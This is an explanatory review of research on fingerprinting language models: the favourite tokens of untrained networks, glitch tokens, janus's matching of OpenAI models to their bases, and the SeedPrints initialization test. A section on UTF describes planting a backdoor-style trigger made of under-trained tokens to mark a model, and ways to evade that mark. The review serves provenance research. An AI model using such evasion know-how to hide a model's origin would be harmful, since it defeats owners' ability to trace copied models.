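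Two networks can also each give a constant response that differs from the other's. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies models that read a table of labelled rows and then predict the label of a new row. It proves that if a model's attention ends up weighting the labelled rows equally, the model makes the same prediction for all sufficiently strange rows. That prediction depends on the model's weights as well as the labelled rows, so the proof allows two models to make different predictions.

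### Default outputs of language models

*A Natural Bias for Language Generation Models* (2022) points out that when a language model has no context to go on, its best prediction is the frequency of each token in its training text. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons in the last layer that raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. In a model with 410 million parameters, less certain predictions were closer to the token frequencies. Random tokens might also move predictions toward these frequencies, but they are quite different from readable text in which the next token is hard to predict.

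Fine-tuning can change a network's default output. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024), Kang, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. In one version of the training data, the answers to questions outside the model's knowledge were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, half of those answers were B and half were C. On new questions that it could not answer, the model trained on the first version gave the four letters roughly equal probabilities, while the model trained on the second divided its probability between B and C. Two models from the same base can therefore have different defaults, and a small part of the fine-tuning data may cause the difference.

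In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think about?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) tested 16 language models from four families with prompts that had almost no content, such as "Actually," or a bare punctuation mark. They left out the formatting that normally surrounds a user's message because models given that formatting tended to ask what the user wanted. The 256,000 resulting texts differed clearly by family. Programming and mathematics made up 52% of the output from OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. Religious content made up 4.6% of DeepSeek's output but less than 0.05% of GPT-OSS's. Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions, and Kwon and Zou suspect that Qwen's training data contained many such questions.

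The families also differed in how often they got stuck repeating a phrase, from 1.9% of texts for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes similar loops after unreadable strings of characters from several scripts. The models often wrote that the prompt made no sense and mentioned a reasonable response, such as asking for clarification, but then kept generating text. The paper's examples were selected, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

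Near-empty prompts can thus help tell model families apart. But because the developers used different data, designs and seeds, the responses don't show which of these makes the families respond differently. If Kwon and Zou are right about the exam questions, an unrelated model trained on similar material might produce them too.

### Favourite tokens before any training

For each seed, the untrained 1.2-billion-parameter network in *Transformers Are Born Biased* predicted one token disproportionately often, although one might expect a network that has learned from no data to predict all tokens about equally often. Li and colleagues also tested two smaller designs, recording which token had the highest logit at the end of each random sequence. Both seeds used the same embeddings and output weights, so any difference in the most frequently predicted token had to come from the layers in between.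 The table gives the share of sequences in which that token had the highest logit.

| Untrained network | Seed | 64 tokens | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, small | 42 | 2.60% | 4.85% | 5.20% |
| GPT-2 style, small | 43 | 3.00% | 5.25% | 6.75% |
| GPT-2 style, 1.2 billion parameters | 42 | 3.95% | 6.20% | 6.35% |
| GPT-2 style, 1.2 billion parameters | 43 | 5.20% | 7.45% | 10.20% |
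| LLaMA style, small | 42 | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.07% |
| LLaMA style, small | 43 | 0.09% | 0.06% | 0.07% |

If a GPT-2-style network chose evenly among its roughly 50,000 tokens, each would receive about 0.002% of the predictions. The paper gives the number of sequences as 10,000, but its significance figures for the GPT-2-style networks fit 2,000. The preference is far beyond chance either way. In 2,000 even draws, the most frequent token would usually appear two or three times, while a token with a 2.6% share would appear 52 times.

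The small GPT-2-style network was less consistent than the larger one. With seed 43 its favourite stayed the same at all three lengths, but with seed 42 it changed whenever the length did. Investigators should therefore compare favourites using sequences of equal length. The table covers only two seeds for each design, too few to estimate how often unrelated seeds share a favourite.

The preference almost disappears in the small LLaMA-style network. Its top token appeared 6 to 9 times in 10,000 sequences, and chance would usually produce a top count of 4 or 5. The top token also changed with sequence length for both seeds. Li and colleagues still call the preference robust across architectures, and they don't explain why it is so much weaker here.

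### Why random weights produce a favourite

Just before its output, the network represents each sequence as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. The cosine similarity of two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Random sequences should give arrows at nearly right angles, but Li and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.46 in an untrained 12-layer network.

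Each transformer layer combines attention with a small feedforward network that processes every position separately. When Li and colleagues removed attention, the similarity was still 0.25, but it dropped to about 0.0001 when they removed the feedforward networks instead. The effect therefore starts in the feedforward networks, and attention makes it stronger.

A simplified feedforward network with ReLU shows how this happens. Take two independent random inputs, and let u and v be the weighted sums that they produce at the same node. In a wide layer with random weights, u and v behave like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and some standard deviation s. ReLU turns them into max(0, u) and max(0, v), which can't be negative, so their averages are above zero:

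E[max(0, u)] = E[max(0, v)] = s / √(2π).

Because u and v are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages:

E[max(0, u) · max(0, v)] = s² / (2π).

The average square of one output is half of what it would be without ReLU, since ReLU removes the negative half:

E[max(0, u)²] = s² / 2.

The expected cosine similarity is the first of these last two quantities divided by the second:

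(s² / (2π)) / (s² / 2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32.

The nodes' outgoing weights then mix these numbers at random, which hardly changes the angle between two arrows if the layer is wide. Li and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.31 after one such block and 0.49 after two. They prove that the similarity keeps rising towards 1 as more blocks are stacked.

The result is different for tanh, an activation that treats positive and negative numbers symmetrically. Its average output is zero, so the average product is also zero, and the arrows stay at right angles through any number of layers. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth version of ReLU. GELU is close to a straight line near zero, but normalization spreads its inputs widely enough for GELU's asymmetry to matter.

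Attention strengthens the effect by averaging. In an untrained transformer, it gives nearly equal weight to all the tokens it can see. Suppose T tokens have arrows of length 1, and any two of them have an expected similarity of ρ. The average arrow of one sequence and the average arrow of another then have an expected product of ρ. The expected squared length of each average arrow is ρ + (1 − ρ)/T, because the parts that differ between tokens largely cancel. The similarity of the two averages is therefore

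ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/T), which equals T / (T + π − 1) when ρ = 1/π.

For 128 tokens, the formula gives 128/130.14, or about 0.98, which matches the experiment. If ρ is 0, the result is 0 for any T, which explains why attention alone produced no similarity. The formula also fits the table, where preferences are stronger for longer sequences. Similarity in real transformers is well below 0.98, partly because each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing the input, which preserves some differences between sequences.

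A common direction favours certain tokens because each logit measures how well the final hidden vector aligns with that token's output weights. This vector is the sum of a part shared by all sequences and a part specific to each one. The shared part adds the same amount to a given token's logit every time, and it adds the most to the token whose weights align best with it. The sequence-specific part adds a random amount to the logit of each of tens of thousands of tokens, so even a strongly favoured token has the highest logit only a few percent of the time. Li and colleagues tested 100 untrained networks, and in 76% of them the token best aligned with the common direction was also the most frequent prediction.

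The direction depends on the random seed. ReLU gives every node a positive average activation, and the random weights leading out of the nodes combine those averages into a particular direction. Different weights give a different direction and usually a different most common output.

This reasoning may also explain why the LLaMA-style network had almost no preference. LLaMA models normally use a gated activation, which multiplies each node's output by a second weighted sum of the inputs. In an untrained network, that second sum is negative as often as it is positive, so the positive averages should nearly cancel. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is correct, favourite tokens would be a poor way to identify the initialization of the many current language models that use gated activations.

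### Favoured classes in untrained classifiers

Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023) had already described a similar effect in classifiers in *Initial Guessing Bias*. They passed pictures of cats and dogs through untrained networks. A network with tanh usually labelled about half of the pictures "dog". A network with ReLU and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each group of nodes, usually gave nearly all the pictures the same label. Across many initializations, neither label was more common than the other.

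Francazi and colleagues measure the strength of this bias with a ratio. The numerator is how much an output node's average varies between initializations, and the denominator is how much the node's output varies between inputs. If the ratio is large, one class starts so far ahead that few inputs can change the result. For a single ReLU layer, 1/π of the total variation is common to all inputs, so the ratio is (1/π)/(1 − 1/π), or about 0.47. Max pooling and inputs not centred on zero increase the ratio. Extra layers also increase it, but only if there is already some bias.

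The position of the normalization steps also affects a network's initial predictions. *Where You Place the Norm Matters* (Francazi, Lucchi and colleagues, 2025) found that normalization after the activation keeps them balanced, while normalization before it often leaves one class strongly favoured. When a network's design leads it to favour one class, its random weights determine which.

Training has to remove most of this bias for the classifier to become accurate. If there are C balanced classes and the network assigns a share G of its inputs to the class it predicts most often, its accuracy is at most 1 − (G − 1/C). With two classes and G = 90%, that limit is 60%. In experiments by Francazi and colleagues, stronger initial biases took longer to disappear.

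### Which responses can identify a model

The two findings are compatible because training changes what determines a network's default output. In an untrained network, the default depends on the random weights, so it can identify the seed. Training moves the default towards the class shares or token frequencies in the data, which are the same for every seed. A trained network's most common response to noise is therefore unlikely to reveal its initialization, although a fainter trace might survive elsewhere in its outputs.

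The number of possible outputs also limits how much a default can reveal. If there are two classes and each is equally likely to be the default, half of all unrelated untrained networks will match a given one. With 50,000 equally likely tokens, only one in 50,000 would. So a cat-and-dog classifier that returns only labels is hard to identify by its default, even before training.

An investigator who can see full probabilities can learn more by sending many noise inputs, subtracting the network's average response and studying how the remainder changes from one input to the next. Two networks with the same best constant guess could still differ in that remainder. Kang and colleagues measured how far outputs were from the constant, but not whether the remaining variation was similar in related networks and different in unrelated ones. A fingerprint based on noise would work only if that variation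 were repeatable and specific to the model or lineage.

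## Can tokens a model never learned reveal its base model?

A language model's vocabulary can include tokens that rarely appeared in its training text, and prompts containing these tokens sometimes produce very odd output. In February 2023, a researcher writing as janus used such output to match several of OpenAI's models to their base models. Some of the matches are strong, but they don't establish the idea that motivated the test, which was that the models' random initialization caused the resemblance.

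### How a token misses its training

A tokenizer cuts text into tokens. Developers often build it from a different, smaller collection of text than the model's training text. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly joins neighbouring tokens that often occur together. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text can therefore get its own token even if it barely appears in the model's training text. One such string is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username with a space in front. It is one of the 50,257 tokens in the GPT-2 vocabulary, which OpenAI reused for GPT-3.

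Land and Bartolo (2024) systematically studied these under-trained tokens in *Fishing for Magikarp* and found that a single document can be enough to create one. They traced several tokens of StarCoder2, a family of models for programming, to one file of Wordle solutions. Byte-pair encoding also leaves fragments in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary kept " TheNitrome" after the tokenizer had extended it to " TheNitromeFan", so the model rarely receives the shorter token.

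The loss changes a token's input embedding only when the token occurs in the training batch. If it never occurs, the only remaining influence is weight decay, which in its common form multiplies the embedding by a number slightly below 1 at every step. With a constant learning rate η and decay strength λ, the embedding after t steps is

e(t) = (1 − ηλ)^t · e(0),

where e(0) is the random initial embedding. If ηλ is 0.00001, then 100,000 steps shrink the embedding to 37% of its original length but leave its random direction unchanged. Without weight decay, it keeps its initial value exactly.

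The output weights behave differently. For token i, the usual loss has the gradient

(p(i) − y(i)) · h,

where p(i) is the token's predicted probability, h is the final hidden vector, and y(i) is 1 if the token is the correct answer and 0 otherwise. For a token that is never correct, the gradient is always p(i) · h, so each step pushes the token's weights away from h. All unseen tokens get a similar push and drift in a shared direction. Some models, including GPT-2, use the same numbers for input embeddings and output weights. In those models, the embedding of an unseen token does not simply stay where it started.

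Land and Bartolo used these patterns to pick the 2% of tokens in each model whose embeddings looked least trained, then prompted the model to repeat them. They confirmed a token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% on three highly repetitive prompts. Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. The number depended heavily on whether the tokenizer and model were trained on the same data. GPT-NeoX 20B, for which they were, had only 10 confirmed tokens, while OLMo, which uses the same tokenizer but different training data, had 178.

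Newer models still have such tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports of "glitch tokens", which make a model's output inconsistent with its input, in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. The paper's own definition also covers tokens that a model can't spell or whose letters it miscounts. By that definition, 17.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary and 11.9% of Qwen3.8-27B's are glitch tokens. Many of these are probably not under-trained, since a model can use a word correctly and still miscount its letters.

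A model may fail to repeat a token that it did learn. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it returned a Malayalam word for "people". The meanings are close, so the model had probably learned something about the original word. In the related open model GPT-oss, about 936 tokens had very short embeddings and had probably never occurred in training. But many of the oddest tokens, including several in Abkhaz, had unusually long embeddings.

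### Which tokens fail, and what comes out instead

Rumbelow and Watkins discovered the odd behaviour in early 2023, after grouping the token embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an independent model with the same tokenizer. Their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, reports how well three models copied 85 of the anomalous tokens. The small GPT-2 model copied 21% of them, the largest GPT-2 model 51% and GPT-J 20%. All three copied 89–100% of random nonsense strings. Unfamiliar strings are therefore not hard to copy in themselves, probably because the tokenizer breaks most of them into familiar pieces.

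If two models fail to repeat the same token, that is better evidence that they share a tokenizer than that they share a base model. GPT-J and Phi-2 are independent models, but Land and Bartolo confirmed that " SolidGoldMagikarp" is under-trained in both. Both models use the GPT-2 tokenizer, and both were probably trained on text quite unlike the text used to build it.

The same problem affects tests of closed models. Land and Bartolo found that Mistral's "medium" model could not repeat strings that are typically under-trained in Llama 2 models. This fits a leak suggesting that the model derives from Llama 2 70B, but an unrelated model with Llama 2's tokenizer might fail on many of the same strings. An investigator who only wants to identify the tokenizer can use token counts, which is simpler. *Identifying Pony Alpha* (2026) describes checking whether an anonymous model was GLM-5 from the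 number of tokens the service counted in requests and responses.

The words a model produces in place of the token may be more specific to that model. Rumbelow and Watkins collected thousands of responses from davinci-instruct-beta, an early GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They estimate that about 15% contained the fragment " newcom", as in "newcomer". They saw no sign of this in GPT-2 or GPT-J, although all these models share a tokenizer.

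Many of these tokens led the model to produce different text on different attempts, even when the researchers set it to always choose the most probable next token. Small variations in the hardware's arithmetic might decide between two nearly equal options. If so, the underlying probabilities would be a more stable fingerprint than the text.

### Matching OpenAI's models to their bases

OpenAI offered GPT-3 base models in four sizes, called ada, babbage, curie and davinci, and later added code-davinci-002, a model for programming. It also offered "Instruct" models, which follow requests better. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe this approach, in which OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 with human feedback.

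janus's hypothesis started from the random embedding of an unlearned token. By chance, this embedding might lie near some concept that the model has learned, which would explain why the model produces a particular wrong word. Models trained from the same initialization should then give similar odd responses, while models from different initializations should give unrelated ones. The idea came from the 2023 proposal for stopping dangerous training runs early.

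The first evidence came from the text the models generated. In the thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* (2023), janus described asking them to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp". The base model code-davinci-002 often produced "distribute" or "disperse". Among its descendants, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT settled on "distribute", and text-davinci-002 settled on "disperse". The smaller base models' output varied too much to compare this way, so janus turned to probabilities.

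The prompt was "Please can you repeat back the string ' SolidGoldMagikarp' to me?" For some models, janus added the start of an answer, such as "The word is" and an opening quotation mark. Next, janus chose a token that the Instruct model strongly favoured and looked up its probability in each of the five base models after the same prompt. In the table, the ratio is the highest of these five probabilities divided by the second highest.

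| Instruct model | Favoured token | Highest base model | Runner-up | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | "Re", 24.4% | ada, 0.296% | davinci, 0.204% | 1.5 |
| text-babbage-001 | "An", 65.2% | babbage, 0.461% | code-davinci-002, 0.186% | 2.5 |
| text-curie-001 | "Go", 11.9% | curie, 2.79% | code-davinci-002, 0.0072% | 390 |
| text-davinci-002 | "dis", 99.99% | code-davinci-002, 32.0% | davinci, 0.037% | 860 |
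| text-davinci-003 | "dist", 99.8% | code-davinci-002, 32.7% | ada, 0.057% | 580 |
| text-davinci-001 | "inc", 67.2% | babbage, 0.016% | code-davinci-002, 0.0065% | 2.5 |
| davinci-instruct-beta | "e", 22.8% | babbage, 0.072% | davinci, 0.057% | 1.3 |

In three striking matches, the favoured tokens of text-curie-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were hundreds of times more probable in one base model than in any other. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) confirms that code-davinci-002 was the base model for the last two.

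The matches for ada and babbage are much weaker. janus counted both as successes but found no clear match for the two models at the bottom of the table. In the same analysis, janus identifies davinci as the base of text-davinci-001, but davinci came third, with a sixth of babbage's probability. The ratio in favour of babbage, the wrong answer, was 2.46, almost the same as the 2.47 for text-babbage-001, where babbage is the expected answer. Any reasonable cut-off that accepted the match for text-babbage-001 would also accept the wrong match for text-davinci-001.

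The name davinci-instruct-beta suggests that its base was davinci too, but this test could hardly tell the five base models apart. The probabilities they gave to davinci-instruct-beta's favoured token differed by less than a factor of two.

The highest-scoring base model was the expected one in five of seven cases, while random guessing among five candidates would average 1.4 correct. This comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because two of the five successes share a base model and so are not independent, and because janus used three versions of the prompt for different models instead of one fixed test.

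The method can also miss a real relationship. After the prompt in the table, text-davinci-002 gave "dist" a probability of about 0.0000004%, thousands of times lower than any of the base models. A direct comparison on this token would suggest that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are unrelated, although they share a base. According to janus, the probability was so low because fine-tuning had concentrated nearly all of text-davinci-002's probability on its top choice.

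### Why this does not test the initialization

Like any fine-tuned model, an Instruct model shares both its initialization and its pretraining with its base, so either could explain the resemblance. Comparing the candidate base models does not separate the two explanations, because ada, babbage, curie and davinci differ in size as well as in their random weights. The experiment supports the claim that responses to unlearned tokens can help identify a base model, but it does not isolate the effect of initialization.

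It is also unclear whether the proposed mechanism applies to GPT-3. OpenAI has not released the model's embeddings, so outsiders can't check whether those of unlearned tokens stayed near their initial values. If GPT-3 uses the same embeddings for input and output, as GPT-2 does, the embeddings of unlearned tokens would have drifted. Even an unchanged embedding would not determine the response on its own, because the layers that process it change during training. Two models could start with the same random embedding for " SolidGoldMagikarp" and later associate the token with different words.

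The unlearned token may not be necessary, because a fine-tuned model is likely to resemble its base on many ordinary prompts. janus published no comparison in which a familiar word replaced " SolidGoldMagikarp", so it is unknown how much the token contributes. This matters most for weak matches such as "Re" and "An", which could begin many ordinary words. A match on "disperse" is stronger evidence, because it is a strange response to a request to repeat a username.

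The experiment also provides no error rates. janus reported similar results with other unlearned tokens but showed figures only for this one. All seven Instruct models came from OpenAI, and each probably had its base among the five candidates. A model from another company would also have had a highest-scoring candidate, and nobody measured how large the ratio would typically be in that case. The experiment can no longer be repeated because OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* set a retirement date of 4 January 2024 for all the Instruct models in the table and four of the five base models.

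### Planting a fingerprint in unused tokens

A developer who expects others to copy a model can plant a fingerprint in it before release. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2025) did this in *UTF* with under-trained tokens. They strung together 11 to 15 of them at random as a secret input, chose five more as the required output, and fine-tuned the model on this single pair. The owner can then test a suspect model by sending the secret input and checking whether the five tokens come back. The fingerprint is in effect a harmless backdoor triggered by the secret input, and checking it requires only black-box access.

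Cai and colleagues put one pair in each of four models with about 7 billion parameters, and all four returned the right output. To see whether other inputs would also trigger it, they sent each marked model 500 random token sequences of similar length. None triggered it in AmberChat or Gemma, but 2.8% did in Vicuna and 5.6% did in Llama 2.

The choice of tokens mattered. When Cai and colleagues built the pair from tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, Vicuna and Gemma failed to learn it. Llama 2 learned it but also returned the secret output for 92.6% of the random sequences.

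The fingerprint in Llama 2 also survived further fine-tuning on each of four datasets, covering mathematics, instructions, conversations and multilingual text. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the tokens, because later training that never uses them is unlikely to change the response. A match would therefore be good evidence that a suspect model descends from the marked copy. The fingerprint would not identify models made from the same base before it was added.

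The test with random sequences measures accidental triggering in marked models, not the false positive rate. Measuring that rate would require sending the secret input to unrelated models, and Cai and colleagues report no such test. A false match still seems very unlikely. The researchers treated the least trained 2% of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens as candidates, or 640 tokens. These can fill five positions in about 10^14 ways, and an unrelated model would have to produce the right one.

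Evasion is a more serious problem. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that someone who knows the method could search for the secret input. In the marked Llama 2, about 1 in 18 random sequences produced the secret output, although the person searching would still have to recognize that output.

Ordinary maintenance could also disable the fingerprint. Before the input reaches the model, the repair method in *GlitchPatch* replaces known glitch tokens with other tokens that spell the same text. It fixed an average of 85% of glitch tokens across ten models without changing any weights. Tang and colleagues did not test it on fingerprints, but a secret input made of such tokens would probably stop working because the model would no longer receive the sequence it learned. The repair would also hide many of the natural responses that janus relied on.

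## Can the random initialization be recognised after training?

A trained language model can keep a measurable trace of its random initialization, even though training has replaced its default output. The trace is far too faint to show in a single response. To detect it, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SeedPrints*, tested whether two models started from the same random weights by measuring how their outputs rise and fall together across thousands of noise inputs. They trained small networks from four seeds in each of two designs, and the test linked all eight to their own starting weights.

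The method uses how responses differ between inputs instead of the average response, which in a trained network depends mostly on the training data. It therefore doesn't rely on the tokens that untrained GPT-2-style networks strongly favour. One of the two designs was LLaMA-style, which has almost no such favourites. Tong and colleagues report that about 20% of tokens accounted for 80% of an untrained LLaMA-style network's predictions over 10,000 random sequences. If that 20% is a share of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens, it is close to the 21% expected from picking tokens evenly at random.

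### How the test works

The test has five steps:

1. Generate random sequences. Each position holds a random vector in place of a token's embedding, so no sequence can match a passage that one of the models has memorized.
2. Run both models on the same sequences and record their outputs. These can be the logits or the final hidden vector. Each logit, or each number in the hidden vector, counts as one output dimension.
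3. Average each dimension over all sequences. For each model, select a fixed number of dimensions with the lowest averages, then keep only the dimensions that appear in both selections.
4. For each remaining dimension, calculate how similarly the two models rank the sequences.
5. Check whether these correlations are higher than correlations between random numbers.

Step 4 uses Kendall's rank correlation. Suppose that four sequences produce these values in one dimension:

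| Sequence | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 8 |

Four sequences form six pairs. In five of the pairs, the sequence with the higher value in model A also has the higher value in model B. The exception is sequences 2 and 3. If C pairs agree and D pairs disagree among n sequences, the correlation is

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2) = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

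The correlation is 1 if both models rank the sequences identically, −1 if one ranking reverses the other, and 0 on average if the rankings are unrelated. Only the order matters, so adding 10 to all of model B's values would leave the correlation at 0.67.

For step 5, the program fills two tables with independent random numbers from a normal distribution and calculates their correlations in the same way. A statistical test then gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two models were unrelated. The test is one-sided, so only unusually high correlations count as evidence. Tong and colleagues tried a t-test, which compares averages, and a Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks. They conclude that two models share a lineage if the p-value is below 0.01.

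They do not treat the overlap in step 3 as evidence, because it does not measure how the models rank the sequences. Unrelated networks also overlap a little. If two networks each have 768 hidden dimensions and the program selects 50 from each, about three will match by chance (50 × 50 / 768).

### Lowest or highest outputs

Tong and colleagues chose the lowest-scoring logit dimensions because training typically raises the probability of the correct token and lowers the probabilities of the others. They therefore expected the tokens whose probabilities training lowers to behave more stably over random inputs.

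*Transformers Are Born Biased*, a follow-up by largely the same team, selects the highest-scoring dimensions instead. Li and colleagues reason that the shared direction in the untrained network favours these dimensions, so two models with the same initialization should have many in common. They also use only the hidden vector, because training optimizes the predicted tokens and affects the hidden vector less directly.

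The original argument for using the lowest scores does not apply to the hidden vector, because its entries are not correct or incorrect answers. Random weights are also as likely to lower an entry as to raise it, so the highest and lowest entries might work equally well. Neither paper settles this. Both report the same hidden-state p-values to every printed digit, although one describes selecting the lowest entries and the other the highest. The random baseline alone should have given a second calculation slightly different values. At least one description therefore probably does not match the calculation that produced the p-values, and the follow-up is not an independent replication.

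### A correlation of 0.006

Tong and colleagues tested how much of the initialization survives by comparing an untrained LLaMA-style network with checkpoints from its own training on 10,000 random token sequences. The average rank correlation was about 0.006, and it stabilized above the random baseline. If this figure is a Kendall correlation, the two networks put a random pair of sequences in the same order about 50.3% of the time, compared with an average of 50% for unrelated networks.

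One dimension is not enough to detect such a small effect. For unrelated rankings of n sequences, the standard deviation of Kendall's correlation is

√( 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)) ),

or 0.0067 for 10,000 sequences, which is slightly more than the signal itself. Averaging over 50 independent dimensions would reduce it to 0.0067/√50, or about 0.0009, and a correlation of 0.006 would then stand out clearly. Li and colleagues observed a pattern of this kind with 50 dimensions. The correlations for related and unrelated networks overlapped, but those for related networks were consistently higher.

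### Results from four seeds

Tong and colleagues trained each 12-layer network on about 10 billion tokens of web text. The table gives the range of p-values from the t-test. The first three rows each cover four comparisons per design, and the last two rows each cover two.

| Networks compared | LLaMA-style, logits | LLaMA-style, hidden vector | Qwen-style, logits | Qwen-style, hidden vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
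| Untrained network and its own trained version | 0.002 to 0.006 | 4 × 10^-10 to 0.0006 | 0.0001 to 0.002 | below 10^-20 to 4 × 10^-13 |
| Two untrained networks, different seeds | 0.21 to 0.40 | 0.36 to 0.68 | 0.22 to 0.95 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| Untrained network and a trained one from another seed | 0.48 to 0.95 | 0.04 to 0.43 | 0.52 to 0.80 | 0.03 to 0.29 |
| Trained network and its further-trained descendant | below 10^-20 | below 10^-20 | below 10^-20 to 5 × 10^-9 | below 10^-20 |
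| Trained network and a further-trained one from another seed | 0.62 to 1.00 | 0.73 to 0.94 | 0.43 to 1.00 | 0.26 to 0.61 |

With a cut-off of 0.01, the test was right every time. The first row is the direct evidence that the initialization leaves a lasting trace, because the initialization is the only thing an untrained network and its trained version share that depends on the seed. The hidden vector gave much stronger results than the logits, with which a cut-off of 0.001 would have missed all four LLaMA-style matches.

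Tong and colleagues also conclude that training on identical data in an identical order does not make networks with different seeds look alike. They base this on the third row, where all the trained networks had the same data in the same order. But each pair in that row consists of a trained network and an untrained one, so shared training data could not have made them similar. A proper check would compare two trained networks with different seeds. The last row comes closest, although those networks were trained on the web text in different orders and one of them was then trained on other material.

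This check matters because shared data can make separately trained models respond alike. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 language models 250 factual prompts and compared each model's 20 highest-scoring next tokens, read from a layer near the output. For each pair of models, they divided the number of tokens on both lists by the number on at least one list. This overlap averaged 0.48 for models that shared training data but no weights, 0.39 for fine-tuned models and their bases, and 0.22 for models with no documented relationship. Shared data might affect responses to noise inputs less, but that needs a direct test.

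### Further training and larger models

For the last two rows of the table, Tong and colleagues took a network trained from seed 1000 and continued its training on either children's stories or programming code. The test still matched each descendant to the earlier network, so a relationship between models can remain detectable after a large change in training data. But each descendant inherited everything its parent had learned as well as the initialization, which is probably why these p-values are so much lower than those in the first row. Comparing the descendants with the untrained network from seed 1000 would isolate the effect of the initialization.

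The tests on larger models have the same limitation, because the derived models inherit trained weights. Tong and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with models derived from it. The p-value was about 10^-41 for a finance model after 5 million tokens of further training, but 0.002 for CodeLlama after 500 billion. The method also scored almost perfectly on LeaFBench, a benchmark of models and their derivatives.

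The detailed comparisons therefore isolate the effect of the initialization only up to about 10 billion tokens of training, while current models train on trillions. In ordinary generated text, the influence of initialization shrank as training approached a trillion tokens. In the version of *SeedPrints* published at the International Conference on Learning Representations, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the initial biases as weak but report that their method stays effective under prolonged training.

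### Did the older methods really fail?

Tong and colleagues compared their test with four existing methods that need white-box access. PCS puts each model's weights in one long list and calculates the cosine similarity between the two models' lists. ICS does the same with combinations of weights that stay constant when someone rearranges the network without changing its behaviour. Intrinsic compares how widely the attention weights vary in each layer. REEF compares the models' internal activations on the same inputs. For all four, a score of 0.8 or more counts as a match. The table shows the scores for LLaMA-style networks.

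| Method | Untrained network and its own trained version | Trained network and its descendant after training on code | Trained network and an unrelated one after training on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| ICS | 0.19 to 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Intrinsic | −0.34 to 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| REEF | 0.33 to 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.58 |

None of the methods found a match in the first two columns. A different cut-off would not have helped REEF, because it gave the unrelated network a higher score than the real descendant. Tong and colleagues infer that the older methods mostly track similarities in training data.

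That explanation fits PCS and ICS less well, because both gave related networks higher scores than unrelated ones. With cut-offs of 0.45 for PCS and 0.08 for ICS, both would have been right in every comparison for which the paper lists an individual score. At the fixed cut-off of 0.8, both were already right about all the further-trained Qwen-style models. Choosing cut-offs after seeing the scores makes a method look more accurate than it is, and only four comparisons involved unrelated networks. The paper also gives no scores comparing an untrained network with a trained one from another seed. Still, these figures suggest that a plain comparison of weights can detect a shared initialization after 10 billion tokens, and that the fixed cut-off made this hard to see.

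### A low p-value is not an error rate

A cut-off of 0.01 would give a false positive rate of 1% only if the random-number baseline behaved like real pairs of unrelated models. The experiments are too small to check this. The test flagged none of the 18 distinct pairs of networks with different seeds, but even if the true false positive rate were 15%, 18 independent comparisons would produce no false positives about 5% of the time. These comparisons are also not independent, because they reuse the same four seeds.

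The tests may wrongly flag more than 1% of unrelated pairs, because they treat each dimension's correlation as separate evidence, and the dimensions of a real network can vary together. Suppose a test uses 50 dimensions whose correlations are correlated with each other at 0.1. The variance of their average is then 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9 times what it would be if the dimensions were independent, and a t-test with a cut-off of 0.01 would wrongly flag about one unrelated pair in ten. The actual dependence may be weaker, but three of the 20 hidden-vector p-values for networks with different seeds were below 0.05, compared with about one expected by chance.

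Li and colleagues checked the baseline on roughly 2,500 pairs of untrained networks and found that the correlations followed a bell curve centred on zero. They did not report how many of these pairs would have had a p-value below 0.01. That figure would have measured the false positive rate for untrained networks directly, though not for trained networks that share data.

Other tests are designed to control this error. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares weights and activations, and describes several of its tests as valid by construction, meaning that independently initialized models get a p-value below 0.01 at most 1% of the time if the test's assumptions hold. To check another test that lacks this guarantee, the researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in initialization and data order, and compared them after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion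 and 18 billion tokens. The p-values were spread widely, as they should be for independent models, although one pair is again a small sample.

### Access and disguise

SeedPrints requires considerable access to both models. An investigator has to replace the embeddings with random vectors, which commercial services that accept only text do not allow, and then read either the hidden vector or the logits. Services that return only the most likely tokens would not be enough, because the original method relies on the lowest scores. Wu and colleagues list SeedPrints among the methods that need access to a model's parameters.

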